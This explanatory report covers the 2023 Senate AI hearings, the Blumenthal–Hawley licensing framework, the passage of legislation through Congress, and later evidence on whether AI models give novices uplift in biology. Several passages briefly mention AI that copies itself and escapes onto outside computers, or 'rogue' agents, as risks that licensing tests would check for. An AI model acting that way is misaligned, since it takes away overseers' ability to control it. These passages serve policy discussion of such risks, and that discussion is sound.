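# The 2023 Senate Judiciary AI Hearings and the Blumenthal–Hawley Licensing Framework

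## What were these hearings, and what does it mean to license AI?

In 2023 a subcommittee of the United States Senate held public hearings on how the federal government should regulate artificial intelligence. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican, or ranking member. At the first hearing, on May 16, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress to create an agency to license the most powerful AI models. In September the two senators published the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, a short list of legislative principles with licensing near the top. Congress never enacted the framework, and as of December 2026 federal law does not require anyone to have a license to train or release an AI model.

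### Why the subject came up in early 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use without technical training, on November 30, 2022, and a stronger model, GPT-4, on March 14, 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Three of the six witnesses at the subcommittee's May and July hearings had signed the letter: the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

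Hawley said in May that the hearing could not have happened a year earlier, because hardly anyone outside the field had been thinking about the technology. Blumenthal, the chair, made the same point by opening with a recording in what sounded like his own voice, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Software had cloned the voice from his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words.

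The other motive was regret over social media, where Blumenthal said Congress had "failed to meet the moment." He said it now had a second chance, before the harms of AI became real. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said its members had voted only the week before on four bills about the abuse of children on social media, a problem that had gone almost two decades without attention. He was not sure Congress could do better this time, and he said the Senate was built to slow things down.

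Blumenthal's opening statement listed several remedies: mandatory testing, disclosure of known risks, access for independent researchers, safety labels, bans on some uses, and liability when AI companies cause harm. He cited Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others, as a mistake not to repeat. He did not list licensing, which Altman raised in his testimony the same morning.

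### What a subcommittee can do

Most Senate committees divide their work among subcommittees. The one relevant here is the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. In 2023 it had 11 of the committee's 21 members, six Democrats and five Republicans. A decade earlier, the committee had listed the privacy implications of new technologies among its subjects. Blumenthal and Hawley had both served as attorney general of their home states, a job that includes suing companies on the public's behalf, and both came to AI as critics of the large technology firms.

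A subcommittee can call witnesses, question them under oath and publish the record. Its members can draft bills, as any senator can. But a subcommittee cannot pass a law, and only a full committee can send a bill to the full Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). Blumenthal was neither the chair of the full committee, who chooses which bills get formal attention there, nor the majority leader, who normally proposes what the Senate takes up on the floor.

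The subcommittee also could not count on handling a bill that its own leaders wrote. The Senate sends each bill to the committee that covers its main subject, and AI falls under several committees. When Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. By then Republicans had won the Senate and Blumenthal had lost the chair. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Durbin Announce Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Assignments for the 119th Congress* lists Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, as chair and Blumenthal and Hawley as ordinary members.

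### From a hearing to a statute

A Senate hearing produces a record and draws attention to an idea, but it does not change the law. The record includes short oral statements, longer written ones, answers to senators' follow-up questions, and material sent in by outsiders. For the May 2023 hearing, that material included letters from the AI company Stability AI and the consumer group Public Knowledge. A bill can advance in the Senate without a hearing.

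Senators publish a framework to show what they would support and to draw comment before they draft a bill. It has no standing in Senate procedure, so they cannot amend it or vote on it. Inside Privacy (2023), a law firm's blog, reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023.

A bill is the proposed law itself, in language that a court could apply. Only a member of Congress can introduce one, usually after lawyers in the Office of the Legislative Counsel have helped write it, and it then receives a number. A bill has to be more specific than a framework, which can refer to "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" without defining the phrase clearly enough for a company to tell whether its model is one.

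Committees ignore most of the bills they receive. If the chair decides to act on one, the members meet for a markup, where they vote on amendments and then on whether to report the bill to the Senate. A reported bill goes onto a calendar, but the Senate may never take it up.

The next obstacle, the filibuster, shaped the politics of AI legislation more than any other. A bill passes with a simple majority of the senators voting, but Senate rules give a simple majority no way to end debate and get to that vote, so opponents can hold a bill up indefinitely. To stop them, sixteen senators sign a motion to limit debate, called a cloture motion. Two session days later the Senate votes on the motion, which needs three-fifths of all senators, normally 60 of 100. Even if it passes, up to 30 more hours of consideration can follow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture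 in the Senate*, most bills can be filibustered twice, first on the motion to take the bill up and again on the bill itself, and the mere threat of a filibuster may persuade the majority leader not to bring a bill up.

In 2023 the Democrats and the independents allied with them held 51 Senate seats. Even if all of them had supported a licensing bill, it would have needed nine Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. Hawley's support for the framework mattered for that reason, but even with his vote, a bill would have needed eight more Republicans.

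The Senate can pass a measure by unanimous consent, without debate or a recorded vote, unless one senator objects. This shortcut works well only for uncontroversial bills. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks*, reported that a Republican objection stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, while two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, went through to the House.

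The House of Representatives must then pass an identical text. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A bill that completes this process becomes a statute, which binds companies and which agencies and courts can enforce. The process must be finished within a single Congress, the two-year period between elections. Otherwise the bill lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

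### Licensing and the other tools

Licensing AI, as the senators and witnesses used the term, means making it illegal to develop or release certain models without prior permission from the government, which can refuse it or later withdraw it. Participants in the debate often mentioned licensing together with other forms of regulation that work quite differently. Medicines are subject to all of these, and Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold in the United States from 1999 to 2004, went through nearly every one.

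Registration is the lightest requirement. For example, a company that makes drugs for the American market must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the details of its factories and a list of its products, so the agency knows who is making what and where to send an inspector. Registering does not mean the FDA has approved anything.

Licensing requires a company to get the government's permission before it acts. Merck could not sell Vioxx until the FDA had reviewed the evidence and approved the drug, and Merck had the burden of proving that the drug was safe and effective. A company must also submit its plans to the FDA before it first gives an experimental drug to people, and the FDA can put the trial on hold. An AI licensing law could similarly require permission before a company trains a model, before it releases one, or at both points. The earlier the requirement applies, the less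 there is for the regulator to examine.

The framework blurred the distinction between registration and licensing. It proposed a licensing regime in which companies developing the most advanced general-purpose models "should be required to register", as quoted by Inside Privacy. The proposal was mild if registering meant filing a form, but among the strictest any senator had put forward for software if it meant obtaining a license that an official could deny. A bill can also impose something close to a license without using the word. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 as prohibiting the deployment of an advanced model until it meets the required safety criteria. Another approach lets a company go ahead unless the government blocks it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block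 unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports a draft of this kind from Senate negotiators.

Testing and audits supply the evidence. A test examines the product, as Merck's clinical trials examined Vioxx, while an audit examines whether the company kept honest records, followed its own procedures and reported what it found. Either can be done without a license, but then a bad result may embarrass a company without stopping it. It also matters who does the work. Drug companies run their own trials, and the FDA checks the data and inspects the sites. AI companies also test their own models, but Hawley and Blumenthal wrote in a September 2026 letter to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

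A recall takes a product off the market after its release, as when Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004 because a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck acted voluntarily, as is usual with drugs, because the FDA can request a recall but cannot order one for most medicines. For AI, the difficulty is partly physical. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot retrieve downloaded copies of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run or modify it. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would create a recall power for AI. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that the bill would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order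 shutdowns.

Liability works through the courts and needs no agency. People who had taken Vioxx, and the families of some who had died, sued Merck, which agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the claims. Liability rules differ in what an injured person has to prove. Under negligence, the claimant must show that the company was careless. Strict liability removes that burden, so a careful company may still have to pay. Some statutes also give injured people a private right of action, meaning they can sue without waiting for a government enforcer. Hawley has come to emphasize liability. At a hearing in September 2026, he described AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, as products whose makers should answer for reckless design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

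The painkiller Vioxx had FDA approval the whole time it was harming people. A license reflects what the regulator knew when it made its decision, so drug law keeps other safeguards in place after approval. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework similarly combined licensing with audits and liability in court.

### Timeline

- **May 16, 2023:** The subcommittee holds its first AI hearing, with Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM.
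- **June 14, 2023:** Hawley and Blumenthal introduce a bill to exclude AI from Section 230.
- **July 25, 2023:** Russell, Bengio and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, testify, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023) records.
- **September 8, 2023:** Blumenthal and Hawley announce the framework.
- **September 12, 2023:** The subcommittee hears from Microsoft, the chip maker Nvidia and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog.
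- **December 2023:** Hawley seeks unanimous consent for the Section 230 bill, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objects.
- **January 10, 2024:** The subcommittee holds a hearing on AI and journalism.
- **January 3, 2025:** A new Congress convenes with a Republican Senate, and all unfinished bills from the previous one lapse.
- **September 29, 2025:** Hawley and Blumenthal introduce the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, numbered S. 2938.
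- **September 15, 2026:** Solender reports that the pair are pressing congressional leaders for a vote on it.
- **September 29, 2026:** Bipartisan talks on a separate safety bill have stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.
- **September 29, 2026:** The White House announces that AI executives have signed voluntary safety commitments.
- **September 30, 2026:** Hawley chairs a hearing on "rogue" AI agents in a different subcommittee, and Altman declines to attend.
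- **October 1, 2026:** Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports a liability bill from Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat.
- **November 3, 2026:** Democrats win both chambers; AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) gives any new AI restrictions steep odds while Donald Trump is president.
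- **November 20, 2026:** Senate Democrats are debating how to regulate AI quickly, and one senator has proposed a select committee, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).
- **January 3, 2027:** The next Congress convenes, on the date given by Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*; S. 2938 lapses unless it has become law by then.

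## What did OpenAI, IBM and Gary Marcus tell senators in May 2023?

The remarks in the cloned voice that opened the May 16 hearing covered disinformation, the exploitation of personal data and social inequality. When Blumenthal asked ChatGPT why it had picked those themes, its answer cited his record on consumer protection and civil rights. Blumenthal thanked Altman for the endorsement, then asked what would have happened if the same software had produced an endorsement of Ukraine's surrender.

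Thirteen senators attended, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript: nine of the subcommittee's 11 members, plus Durbin and three others from the full committee. They questioned the witnesses in seven-minute turns, and the hearing lasted almost three hours. Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. Altman and Montgomery both asked for regulation, but of different kinds. Altman favored a federal agency that would license the most capable models. Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted rules for particular uses of AI and thought existing agencies could enforce them. Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies, wanted an agency with a broader reach than the one Altman proposed.

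### Graham's nuclear comparison

Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, the full committee's senior Republican, asked the bluntest questions. He listed three ways to protect people from a dangerous product: statutes, lawsuits and regulatory agencies. He said nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also governs how companies build one, and he asked whether AI tools should need a license too. Altman said yes, that OpenAI had been calling for it, and that the company would be "enthusiastic" about an agency. Marcus answered "Absolutely." Graham added that the agency should be able to take a license away, which would put a careless company out of business, and Altman agreed.

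Montgomery disagreed. When Graham asked whether the country should have an agency for the technology, she said, "I don't think so." But on licenses, she said, "some of them, potentially, yes." She tried to explain that existing regulators already covered many of the problems, but Graham kept interrupting. He told her he could not understand why anyone would think no agency was needed for what might be the most transformative technology ever.

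Only Altman and Marcus backed a licensing agency. Montgomery rejected the agency outright, and between interruptions she gave a partial answer on licenses that does not appear in her written testimony. Some accounts of the hearing missed this disagreement. The Decoder's *AI critic Marcus and OpenAI's Altman push for regulation* reported that all three witnesses advocated licenses, and other accounts commonly say that all three backed a licensing agency. Senator Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, accurately made the narrower claim that all three agreed that Congress needed to act.

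### The license Altman described

Altman gave the fullest version of his proposal in reply to John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican who wanted concrete answers. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might regulate it badly anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology to kill everyone. He then asked what two or three rules each witness would impose as king or queen for a day.

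Altman said he would form an agency that licensed "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license of a company that broke its safety standards. The standards would focus on tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before release. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. He would also require experts independent of both the company and the agency to audit whether a model met the safety thresholds. When Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules, Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

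Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, could not picture a licensing scheme that would cover such a broad tool. She mentioned a fake picture of Donald Trump under arrest that had gone viral. Altman said requiring labels on generated images would be good policy, and he agreed when Hirono pointed out that this needed no license. He said licensing was for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. It was not for what models could do in 2023, so his proposal would not have covered the products that had prompted the hearing. He was not sure how long the more advanced systems would take to arrive.

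Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, reminded Altman that a licensing law would also have to say which models it covered. Altman said the easiest method would be a compute threshold, based on the amount of calculation that goes into a model. The threshold would have to change over time, because more efficient algorithms would let developers reach the same abilities with less computing. He preferred a capability threshold, which he thought would be more accurate but harder to write. When Ossoff asked which capabilities should count, Altman first wanted to answer later, then offered two, the ability to persuade or manipulate people and the ability to help create novel biological agents.

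The ability to influence beliefs was an odd threshold for a license requirement that was supposed to spare existing models, because GPT-4 might well have met it. Earlier that morning, Altman had told Hawley that AI models' power to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with an election a year away. Marcus had pointed Hawley to a new, unpublished paper reporting that opinionated language models changed their users' views.

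Altman was also inconsistent about when the government would step in, and nobody asked him to choose one stage. In his opening remarks, he spoke of requirements for both the development and the release of a model. When answering Kennedy, he described tests before deployment. Near the end, Hawley asked about the six-month pause proposed in the open letter. Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but that what mattered was standards a model had to pass "before training." A check before training would have to rely on plans or on results from earlier models.

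Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology and needed an agency to oversee it. He asked what could go wrong with such an agency. Altman said regulation might slow American companies enough for China to pull ahead, and might impose costs that OpenAI could bear but startups, independent researchers and open-source projects could not. He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, but that smaller developers would still have to follow some rules because a smaller model could also cause great harm.

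Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, worried that those few leaders would become too powerful. Altman saw some benefit in having only a few, because the government would have fewer companies to watch closely. This view suited him as the head of one of them, but he also said consumers needed enough competitors to have a choice.

### What Altman put in writing

Altman asked for less in the statement he prepared for the hearing. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote that the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities, along with incentives to comply. The "or" left open whether companies would need approval, since a company can register without it. He proposed that the government bring together experts and organizations to write the safety standards and keep them up to date, but he did not propose a new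 agency.

When Altman summarized this aloud, he left out registration and spoke of "licensing and testing." The agency came up later. Marcus called for one in answer to Durbin, and Graham asked Altman directly whether he wanted one, before Altman put it at the top of his list for Kennedy. Altman therefore did ask for a licensing agency under oath, but the request was not in his prepared text.

On June 22, Altman (2023) answered senators' follow-up questions in *Questions for the Record*, supporting "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models. He compared the idea to licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. He said license holders might have to assess a model's risks before deployment and adopt strong security. He again named no agency, and he said it was still an open question how to define the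 models and avoid burdening smaller firms.

Kennedy had also asked for the specific list of tests a model must pass before release, which Altman had promised at the hearing. Altman sent a description of OpenAI's internal process. A safety board reviewed models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones, but not models similar to those already in use. Sometimes the company set a numerical target, such as a refusal rate in some category of risk, and sometimes it judged whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a stable point. Altman enclosed the GPT-4 System Card, OpenAI's public account of the dangers it had looked for in that model and what it had done about them.

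Altman's proposal depended on a list of pass marks, and none of this amounted to one. An outside auditor can check whether a model refuses a given share of harmful requests much more easily than it can check a company's sense that it now understands the risks well enough. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI and other laboratories were still researching standardized tests for dangerous capabilities. An agency that opened in 2023 would have had to develop its own safety standard while already deciding on licenses.

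### IBM's case for regulating uses

Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery*, compared AI to a wrench. A worker can use the same wrench on a desk or an airplane, but the rules for each do not depend mainly on the wrench. IBM called its approach "precision regulation," which meant regulating specific uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

Under IBM's plan, Congress would clearly define high-risk uses of AI and apply the strictest rules to them. A system that helps decide who gets a loan, a home or a job would face many more requirements than a chatbot that recommends restaurants. Companies would have to tell people when they were interacting with AI, and developers would have to disclose technical information about a model's performance and training data. For high-risk uses, companies would also have to assess the effects on the public, including by testing for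 bias. Montgomery wrote that it would be "a serious error" to respond to generative AI by abandoning this approach and regulating AI apart from its applications.

Hirono asked how a rule based on use would distinguish between writing a joke and helping with election fraud when the same chatbot can do both. She ended her turn without waiting for an answer. Her objection is strong for general-purpose models, because the developer does not know what each customer will do with them. Under IBM's approach, the government could still punish fraud after it happens and restrict companies that sell AI specifically for elections. But the approach does less to address concerns about what a model could do regardless of who uses it, which was Altman's reason for wanting licenses.

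Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, asked Montgomery whether the European Union's planned AI Act, which sorted AI products by risk, was the right direction. She said it was very close to what IBM wanted. Returning to the question of an agency, she said she did not want to delay action on present dangers when existing regulators already had authority in their own fields. Coons replied that those regulators lacked resources and many of the legal powers they needed, and Montgomery agreed.

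She seemed to go further with Booker. He noted that several federal agencies regulate cars and asked whether she could imagine AI needing something similarly specific, such as the nimble monitoring agency Marcus had described. "Oh, absolutely. Yes," she said. When he asked whether she would encourage Congress to work out the right agency, her answer moved back toward IBM's position. She said Congress should understand the technology and have the skills and resources to regulate its uses, and finished with "So, yes."

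IBM had not changed its mind since Graham's questions, though that exchange alone suggests it had. Axios' *AI leaders* (2023), published the next day, reported that Montgomery wanted existing agencies to act without waiting for a new one. A week after the hearing, she argued in an opinion article, The Hill's *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*, that a new agency would take years to create and would know nothing about, for example, railroads, which the Federal Railroad Administration understands in detail. She wrote that Congress should concentrate on "making every agency an AI agency" and set up a center of experts to advise the agencies, with no power to regulate.

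On the day of the hearing, the policy analyst Hodan Omaar made the same case in the Center for Data Innovation's *There Is No Master Regulator for All Human Decision-Making* (2023). Omaar argued that regulators need to know the industry they oversee, and that one agency for all AI made as little sense as one agency for all human decisions. This is a good argument about AI in lending or on the railroads, but it does not settle who should examine a general-purpose model before anyone has used it for a particular purpose.

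### What Marcus wanted

Marcus told Durbin that the United States probably needed a Cabinet-level organization for AI. He said the Federal Trade Commission and other agencies could each deal with some of the problems, but there were too many risks and too much to keep up with. He said the work needed technical experts, coordination, and people working on it full time.

Marcus proposed a safety review modeled on the FDA's. Before offering an AI system to the public on a large scale, a company would have to make a safety case, a documented argument that the benefits outweighed the harms, and outside scientists would judge it. After release, an agency would monitor the system and could order the company to recall it. Marcus also asked Kennedy for funding for research into AI that behaves more reliably and ethically.

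Marcus wanted review to depend on the size of the audience, whereas Altman wanted licensing to depend on a model's abilities. Marcus's recurring example was a product that reaches 100 million people without any external review. He said a release to one million or even ten million might be acceptable, because problems could be found while there was still time to act. Under his rule, a popular chatbot would need review even if its abilities were far below Altman's threshold. A very capable model in a small research project would face a lighter requirement, since Marcus (2023), in *Replies to Senate Queries*, suggested that simple registration would be enough for small research deployments.

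In the same written answers he called for "licensing and watermarking" of all deployed generative AI systems, so that people could trace a harm to the system that caused it. Such a license would mainly identify a system, as a license plate identifies a car. He also wanted an FDA-like review for large deployments, so he was using licensing to mean both identification and approval, and a law would have needed to distinguish the two.

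One of Marcus's examples showed how hard the review could be, because the agency would have had to deal with independent programmers as well as companies like OpenAI. He told Hirono that Auto-GPT frightened him. An outside developer had built this open-source software, which let AI systems reach the internet and work with source code, a few weeks after OpenAI released plugins for ChatGPT. Marcus thought an external agency should demand reassurance about cybersecurity before anyone released such a product.

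In his opening statement, Marcus also suggested an international body like CERN, the European physics laboratory, but devoted to AI safety. Durbin asked how such an organization would get authority over companies outside the United States, and Marcus said that was probably above his pay grade. But he thought companies might accept one because training a separate model for each country's rules would be very expensive. Altman backed him and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. He said the United States had some leverage through the supply of advanced chips and its power over the leading companies.

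When Welch asked about the perils of an agency, Marcus agreed with everything Altman had said and added the risk of regulatory capture. He warned that a government might appear to act while little changed, with rules so burdensome that only the big companies could comply. He wanted independent scientists to have access to AI systems before release, partly because he did not think the public should accept the large companies' assurances. He said OpenAI had begun with a promise to work free of financial pressure but was largely beholden to Microsoft seven years later. Marcus, who was sitting beside Altman, also told the senators that he found Altman's fears plainly sincere.

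### Agencies or lawsuits

Blumenthal and Hawley did not agree on the remedy either. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in enforcement, was open to an agency but wary of what Congress would build. Congress could create ten new agencies, he said, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them." He said he could think of five failures for every success in government regulation, and he included the FDA and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Marcus and Altman had held up as models. In closing the hearing, he said Congress's slowness might still be a reason to have an agency.

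Hawley objected more fundamentally that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate," and he thought a century of American history bore this out. He asked instead, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He suggested that Congress could create a federal private right of action for anyone harmed by generative AI, including people who had received false medical or election information, and allow class actions.

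Altman asked whether people could already sue OpenAI. Hawley said that no federal law guaranteed people harmed by generative AI the ability to go to court, and Altman agreed that clearer laws would help. Marcus was more doubtful, saying the plan would make many lawyers wealthy but would be too slow. Hawley asked whether he thought courts were slower than Congress. Marcus said they were in some ways, since litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley replied that the threat of a lawsuit was itself powerful, and asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion.

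Hawley and Marcus were partly talking about different harms. Hawley had in mind a person whom a company had injured. Marcus said he did not want to rule out lawsuits, but he pointed to cases that existing law handled badly, such as a foreign government producing billions of pieces of misinformation. Each piece might do too little damage to any one person to support a claim. As Hawley said, the prospect of a large damages award can make companies careful in advance, but only where a court is likely to find someone liable. Marcus's remedy would also take time, because the agency he proposed could not review anything until Congress created it.

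Montgomery appeared to side with Hawley on the right to sue. When Blumenthal remarked that the duty of care she had suggested fit the idea of a private right of action, she replied, "Yes, that's exactly right." Three weeks later, Montgomery (2023) wrote in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* that IBM wanted the rules enforced through expert agencies "rather than through a private right of action." IBM also wanted federal law to override state laws addressing the same concerns, and it saw no need for a new liability framework, since judges could mostly work through the questions under existing common law. In writing, then, IBM opposed both Hawley's new right to sue and the new agency Blumenthal was considering.

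Altman told Durbin at the hearing that AI needed a new liability framework, and Marcus agreed in his June answers. Altman was more guarded in his own June answers, writing that lawmakers should consider how far existing laws could already apply. He wrote that any new framework should divide responsibility among AI companies, the businesses that build on their models, and users, according to the choices each controlled. He warned that overly strict liability could lead companies to restrict what their models would do, and that lax rules would let them profit while society bore the harm. Marcus wanted companies held responsible for indirect harm as well, such as when someone used their tools to mass-produce misinformation.

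On June 7, three weeks after the hearing, Senator Hawley's office published *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation* (2023), which set out five principles. The first was a right to sue, and the last was a licensing system for companies working on generative AI models, with no exemption for smaller ones. Hawley did not say who would issue the licenses.

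## What did the July 2023 hearing on catastrophic risk add?

In May, Blumenthal had been open to an agency but wary of what Congress would create. Opening the July 25 hearing, he said he had concluded that "we need some kind of regulatory agency." He wanted it to write and enforce rules, and to fund research into defenses against AI that had escaped human control. He did not mind whether Congress called it an agency, an administration or an office, provided it had money and real enforcement power.

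According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Blumenthal then listed the rules on which he thought the two parties were approaching consensus. He began with licensing for companies doing high-risk AI development, a rule missing from his list in May. Independent testers, or preferably the new body itself, would test and audit AI systems. The law would limit some uses of AI in elections and nuclear warfare. Companies would have to label AI-generated material, disclose the limits of their models and give researchers access to data.

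Hawley's opening statement put the right to sue first and did not mention an agency. He thought rights meant nothing to people who could not enforce them in court, and he pointed to the bill he and Blumenthal had introduced in June to exclude AI from Section 230. He worried less about runaway machines than about two or three corporations controlling the technology. He spent his first round of questions on Google's stake in Anthropic. Press reports said Google had paid $300 million for 10 percent or more of the company, and Amodei said that sounded broadly correct.

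The senators' two remedies turned out to be compatible. Later in the hearing, Blumenthal said agencies often become captives of the industries they regulate, and that private rights of action were a good check on this. Hawley had raised the same fear in May to argue against relying on an agency. Blumenthal now used it to argue for both an agency and lawsuits, and the witnesses nodded.

Five senators attended, compared with thirteen in May. All three witnesses had signed a statement that spring ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and their testimony dealt mainly with dangers on that scale. Much of the discussion, though, concerned fake campaign videos, phone scams, musicians' incomes and the low-paid workers in Kenya who had screened violent text for OpenAI.

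### Amodei's warning about biological weapons

Amodei sorted the risks by when he expected them. He said that bias and misinformation were already present and that AI systems escaping human control were further off. He wanted the senators to focus on the period two to three years away, when models might help people misuse biology.

Amodei's evidence was a study that Anthropic had conducted with biosecurity experts over the previous six months. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, which he said helped protect the public from attacks. Anthropic found that the AI models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably.

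*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) describes the findings only in outline, and Amodei offered senators a private briefing. The testimony includes no scores and no comparison with what people could do without a model. There are good reasons not to publish the details of such a study, but without them the public could not check the result.

Amodei extrapolated his forecast from general progress in AI. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Multiplied together, those rates give roughly a six- to twentyfold increase each year. He concluded that there was a substantial risk that models could fill in all the missing steps within two to three years, which would let many more people carry out a large-scale attack.

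This reasoning was incomplete. More computing generally makes models better, but nobody can predict from it when a particular skill will appear, and Amodei gave no measured trend for biology. His written forecast also applied only "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place," a condition he left out of his opening remarks.

Amodei asked Congress to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the trained models that thieves might copy from a company's servers. Hawley followed up by asking what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to AI production. Amodei said it was a serious concern because a very large share of the chips passed through Taiwan. He thought moving production to the United States might take five to seven years, which was longer than the timeline he had forecast.

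Amodei also asked for mandatory testing and auditing, and for money to improve the science of testing, which he said was in its infancy. New models would have to pass safety tests during training and again before release. Outside testers and the government's national security experts would do some of the testing. He accepted that strict standards might slow AI development considerably, and wrote that this might be necessary.

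Amodei's written testimony never mentions licenses. But a mandatory test before release works much like a license if a government official decides whether a model has passed, and at the hearing Amodei called the arrangement "basically prior restraint." He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, oversee the process. He told Hawley that he was "very agnostic" about whether Congress created a new agency or gave more authority to existing ones, as long as it acted fast. He cared more about the tests than about who ran them, unlike Altman, who had put a licensing agency at the top of his list in May.

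### What happened to the forecast

Amodei's estimate of two to three years pointed to mid-2025 to mid-2026. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with the stronger safeguards described in the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Automated filters check users' requests and the model's answers, and block a narrow class of information about biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company also pays outsiders to look for ways around the filters. More than 100 security controls protect the trained model from theft, including limits on how quickly data can leave the computers that store it.

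The safeguards do not prove that the forecast came true. Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL-3 Protections* that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed them. Its red team, which looks for dangerous abilities in its models, later called the decision precautionary and linked it to the models' improving evaluation results. So by the start of the forecast period, Anthropic had not established that the danger was real, but it was no longer confident enough to release a model without the extra protection. Amodei had asked Congress to make safety standards mandatory, but Anthropic adopted these safeguards under its own policy and could remove them if it found that the model did not need them.

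Two studies published in February 2026 tested how much AI models help novices. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used questions and coding tasks done on a computer. Novices with AI models got more than 17 percent right, compared with about 5 percent for those with only the internet. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the average score was 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without it. Novices with AI often scored close to or above human experts.

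Laboratory work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a sequence of tasks that included growing cells and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). Because only nine people succeeded, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its results are compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than two and a half times as likely. The one sign of a benefit was in growing cells. Among participants who stayed for the whole study, 80 percent of those with AI succeeded at this task, compared with 63 percent of the others.

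So far, the evidence supports Amodei's forecast about knowledge better than his forecast about attacks. Models now give beginners a lot of specialist information, but the trial did not show that this information enables them to complete the laboratory work. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it does not establish what newer ones can do. Neither study tested people with some training in biology, who would need less help. The forecast is also hard to judge because Amodei was predicting what would happen without safeguards, and his company then introduced them.

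### Bengio's licenses for companies and people

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, named four factors that governments could influence (Bengio, 2023, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*). The first is access, meaning who can use or modify powerful AI and under what supervision. The second is alignment, meaning whether a system acts as its operators intend and in keeping with society's values. The third is intellectual power, which depends on a system's algorithms, computing resources and data. The fourth is scope of action, meaning how much a system can affect, so a system that controls weapons is more dangerous than one that controls a building's heating.

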